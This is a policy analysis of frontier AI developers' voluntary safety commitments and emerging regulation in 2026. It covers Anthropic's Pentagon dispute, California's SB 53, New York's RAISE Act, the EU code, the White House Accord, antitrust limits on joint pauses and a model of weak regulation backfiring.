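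The example assumes that researchers were equally effective wherever they worked. A company loses less protection when the people who leave had little influence over it, and Leike wrote that his team at OpenAI had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. People who leave can also keep pressing the company from outside. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the company's terms for embedded evaluators unacceptable. Leaving to start another frontier developer is harder to defend on these grounds, because it may take careful people from an existing company and add a competitor.

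### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A customer can also punish a developer for holding to a stricter standard. Anthropic wanted assurances from the US Department of Defense that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions on lawful uses and in early 2026 designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with both the department and military contractors.

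Courts have since disagreed about the government's response. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the main designation two to one, with the majority accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models could be a security risk.

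Other developers took the work on terms Anthropic had rejected. xAI agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. That agreement also allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and barred its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance. The weapons limit still depended on rules the government could change, whereas Anthropic had wanted a limit that would hold even if those rules changed.

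All the pressures that Amodei describes were present. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store rankings in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the same limits, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over its agreement. This pressure may have influenced the wording of OpenAI's contract, but the company did not refuse the government's terms. A rival that copied Anthropic would have lost a large customer and risked the same designation.

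Anthropic's standard was weaker than an earlier one. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between Claude and a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Krishan (2026) writes in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that the attack killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even the reported use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

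Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", and that they might have avoided this race if they had pressed earlier for their voluntary commitments to become law. The government strengthened those incentives in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal limited what its model could do for the military, but the military could turn to OpenAI and xAI, and every other developer had seen how a refusal could hurt a company.

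## Can one developer's practice become a rule for all?

Laws can bind developers that weren't persuaded by a rival's example or by competition for staff. A careful developer can help bring about such laws by adopting a safety measure and showing that a company can carry it out and still compete. If legislators then write the measure into law, the developer's rivals have to comply. The developer deserves less credit if legislators would have acted anyway, and the law reduces total risk less if it only requires what rivals were already doing.

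### From safety policy to statute

California, New York and the European Union have all turned parts of AI developers' voluntary frontier safety policies into rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is formally optional, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the mandatory AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
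| Main targets | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Write a framework, assess risks before release, usually with outside evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office |
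| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

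Under SB 53, each company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, but it must publish them, and California's attorney general can sue if it doesn't follow them. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore did not stop Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its promise to pause. The maximum fine is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the main duties.

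Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, and argued that it formalised what Anthropic and several rivals already did. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that would have let the state sue over some unsafe practices before they caused a catastrophe. Anthropic asked for amendments to narrow this power, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

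New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the bill as too broad and worried about heavy fines for small companies. Its sponsors replied that it did not apply to small companies. Legislators later agreed to model the bill much more closely on California's SB 53. This weakened it by removing the ban on unsafe releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

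The European code is the most demanding of the three. A company that signs its safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. It has to consider biological and other mass-casualty weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Apart from manipulation, these are close to the dangers covered in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. Mistral joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act, then signed the code.

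Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for these rules. METR proposed safety policies before any company had one, independent experts drafted the European code, and a panel that Newsom appointed after his veto recommended much of what went into SB 53. Working examples from several companies probably helped most by making it hard to argue that nobody could comply. For companies that already had a policy, the laws mainly make ignoring it riskier.

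### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to a series of alarming AI safety failures. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies taking responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

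Each company promised four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team makes sure these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator is the third layer, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The third layer resembles the outside evaluation that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier, but without a promise of employee-like access.

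The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and no penalty for missing any of the dates.

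*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. That would make it easier for one company's practice to become the standard for all six, but the companies would also help decide how demanding the standard was.

Gan applied his race model to the accord and concluded that the accord can reduce risk but will not slow the race. Each company can still choose how much computing power to spend on capability research, and it still gains as much from arriving early. The accord can help only by increasing safety work or making it more effective. Even if the auditors led every company to devote five times as large a share of its computing power to safety research, total risk would fall less than a third as much as it would under a common rule on speed.

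The accord mentions that the four layers could become law. Gan notes that this would make them compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed. His model can't show how good the audits will be. An auditor who finds a serious fault before a release might prevent a catastrophe that no general increase in safety research would have prevented. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find, so outsiders may not learn whether this has happened.

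### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic had already asked for more than the accord provides. In June 2026 it called for compulsory tests for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law, which Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) describes in detail. The table compares them with what Anthropic does voluntarily and what American rules already require.

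| Principle | What Anthropic does now | Existing American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | SB 53 covers part of this |
| Compulsory testing by the government or licensed organisations, with power to block releases and training | Lets government institutes test some models | Voluntary federal access before release |
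| Outside evaluators with roughly employee-like access | Hosts a METR team | The accord's voluntary auditors |
| A waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve its successors | Waits 14 days, against the 60 to 90 that Amodei proposes for everyone | None |
| Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Has delayed its next training run by six weeks | None |

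The last two principles would bring the law closest to Gan's common rule. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the fifth would bar a company from training or deploying a model above a capability threshold until its safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic's own measures are much weaker than what it proposes for everyone, and Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. But the measures give legislators some evidence about whether a waiting period is practical. If Anthropic finds that researchers can't keep a new model out of capability work for even 14 days, a law requiring 60 days would need better enforcement than Anthropic's own.

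None of the five principles is federal law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for them outside Anthropic. Their chances may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. The party's Senate leadership has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so many Republicans would have to support the bill. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some might, because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

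### Industry pressure against safety rules

Companies also use their influence to weaken or prevent rules. In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order asking developers for access to new frontier models 90 days before release. Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from investors including Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The version he signed in June asked for 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), so testers under the voluntary scheme would have a third of the time to examine a dangerous model.

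Political spending has made support for safety rules riskier for legislators. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It favours light national rules over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress, so other legislators could see that sponsoring a similar bill might make them targets too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was about a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with.

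Industry opponents of state rules have also tried to have them overridden (preemption). In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws that would have put no federal safety rules in their place. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a later proposal to override these laws by federal law without creating a new regulator. Congress has not enacted it. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it could undo much of what companies and legislators had achieved in the states.

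Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every safety rule. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of Amodei's strategy, agrees on both points.

Anthropic's own lobbying has not always matched this position. In October 2026, federal legislation that the company had drafted became public. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that this put Anthropic on the defensive. Amodei later said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his staff had gone further than intended and that he had not read it himself, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes). *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he admitted its provisions on overriding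 state law were too broad. But he denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. He said that the company had always sought the strictest rules that could realistically pass, and that this had annoyed both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates.

That strategy is hard to assess from outside. A company that asks for modest rules because stricter ones would fail behaves much like a company that prefers modest rules. Anthropic's promise to support all five principles will be easier to check, because Congress may soon have bills that contain only some of them.

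### Does a leading company want rules that burden its rivals?

Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, meaning shaping rules to serve the regulated company instead of the public. An established company can afford lawyers, auditors and testing teams that a newcomer can't. Complying with a law at $20 million a year would cost 4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. Karpf objects to a plan from the company winning the race, and would stop entrusting Amodei with so much power even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

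Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation. According to Lawfare, he repeatedly answers that the rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. SB 53 follows this approach. It places only a few light duties on developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and none of its main duties on developers that have never trained a model above the computing threshold. Amodei's five principles would likewise apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

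This is a good reply on behalf of start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but it is less reassuring for a developer that is just catching up with Anthropic. A rule that delays everyone equally leaves them in the same order, which benefits whoever is ahead. But the company with the most capable model would usually be the first to reach a capability threshold and have a release blocked.

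A law could benefit Anthropic and also make the public safer, so Anthropic's motives don't determine whether the law is good. A more useful test is whether each rule addresses a specific danger and exempts companies that don't pose it, and whether someone other than the leading developers decides who has complied.

### Why developers can't simply agree among themselves

A private agreement to slow down could take effect sooner than a law, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as always illegal, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, warns that a joint pause is a hard case. Developers that agree to stop work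 on a dangerous kind of model are also agreeing to restrict output, which is a classic antitrust offence.

Sharing test methods or accident reports is much easier to defend. Even so, Felstead argues that legal uncertainty can discourage companies from cooperating in ways a court would probably allow. He suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025.

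On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slower pace amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed to something. Similar public statements are not enough by themselves, and the companies' later behaviour hardly resembles a coordinated slowdown. But the suit gives cautious company lawyers another reason to keep executives from discussing training schedules with rivals.

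Felstead proposes several remedies. An existing law gives joint research ventures the more lenient rule of reason and limits the damages they can face, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could extend it to temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger. It could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue guidance on safety cooperation to replace the general guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal as an FTC commissioner, is now a vice-chair of the White House's AI task force.

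Gan sees the same problem in the accord, whose signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards. He thinks the law could distinguish standards for safety and research speed from agreements on prices. But he does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless, and companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices. A statute largely avoids the problem, because companies that obey it don't have to agree with one another. American law also generally protects companies that lobby together for legislation. Antitrust law is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a voluntary pause than to a campaign for a compulsory limit.

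Enforcement matters under either arrangement because, as Gan notes, a developer that secretly speeds up while everyone else goes slowly still improves its chance of winning. The accord's auditors could look for this, but only if someone sets a speed limit for them to check.

### When weak rules backfire

A poorly placed rule can make AI less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. The developer chooses how much safety to build in, β₀. The specialist can then add more, which brings the finished product to β₁. In the simplest version, safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue:

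Developer's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each company. The cost grows with the square of the amount, so each unit costs more than the last.

Suppose r is 4, the companies split revenue equally and both costs are 1. Each company then earns 2 from every unit of safety, whoever adds it, so each adds one unit and the product reaches a safety level of 2. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8, which is below its current level. The developer can then stop its own safety work, and the specialist will still have to reach 1.8 alone. The developer saves more than it loses in revenue, so it stops, and safety falls to 1.8.

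| Rule | Safety from developer | Safety from specialist | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Specialist must reach 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In this example, a minimum between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety, and a lower one has no effect. A higher one increases safety, but the specialist does nearly all the work and makes no profit. Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring effect occurs in a wide range of settings, as long as, without the rule, the developer would have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit.

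Setting a minimum for both companies solves the problem, because the developer can no longer leave the work to the specialist. In the last row, both companies even earn more than they would without any rule. Each wanted the other to do more safety work but couldn't make it do so, and the regulation commits them both. In an example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that a minimum for the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe. When the developer also has to meet a minimum, no product is less safe than it was without regulation.

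SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code all place duties on the developers of general-purpose models, so they avoid the mistake described in this model. A federal law that overrode the state rules for developers but left rules for particular uses in place would come closer to making that mistake. However, the model assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce a minimum. SB 53 sets no minimum, because each company writes its own framework. The law may avoid backfiring but still do little to make the least careful company safer.

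### Which developers do the rules miss?

The accord covers only six companies, all American, and Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it. SB 53, by contrast, can apply to a developer based outside the United States, and the European AI Act covers any company that offers its model in the EU, including one that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk. But California and the EU would find it hard to collect a fine from a company that has no staff or property there. No Chinese developer was among the European code's original signatories.

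Thresholds based on training computation exclude some very capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with a little over half the computation of the European threshold, and far less than the Californian one. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users, but California would have to change its law to cover models below its threshold. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, a fixed threshold will miss more capable models unless legislators lower it.

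Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate after release, because even a court order can't recall the downloaded copies. SB 53's main duties don't apply to an American business that runs a Chinese open-weight model for its customers, because the business didn't train the model. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has proposed that the White House task force's priorities include the security of open-weight models and talks between the United States and China.

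How much these gaps matter depends on the kind of danger. Suppose five developers each have a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a law halves the risk at three of them. If the hazards are independent, total risk falls from 41.0% to 30.6%, more than half of the reduction the law would achieve if it covered all five. If attackers can always choose the model with the weakest safeguards, total risk stays at 10%. American rules can therefore do a lot to prevent accidents inside American companies, but they mostly just delay misuse until an open-weight model with similar capabilities is available.

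A limit on speed has a similar problem, because foreign developers could use the delay to overtake those who slow down. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to take part. Amodei wants to protect the American lead with stricter controls on chip exports, barriers to Chinese use of foreign data centres and better security for model weights. He also wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither has agreed to limit how fast its companies develop AI.
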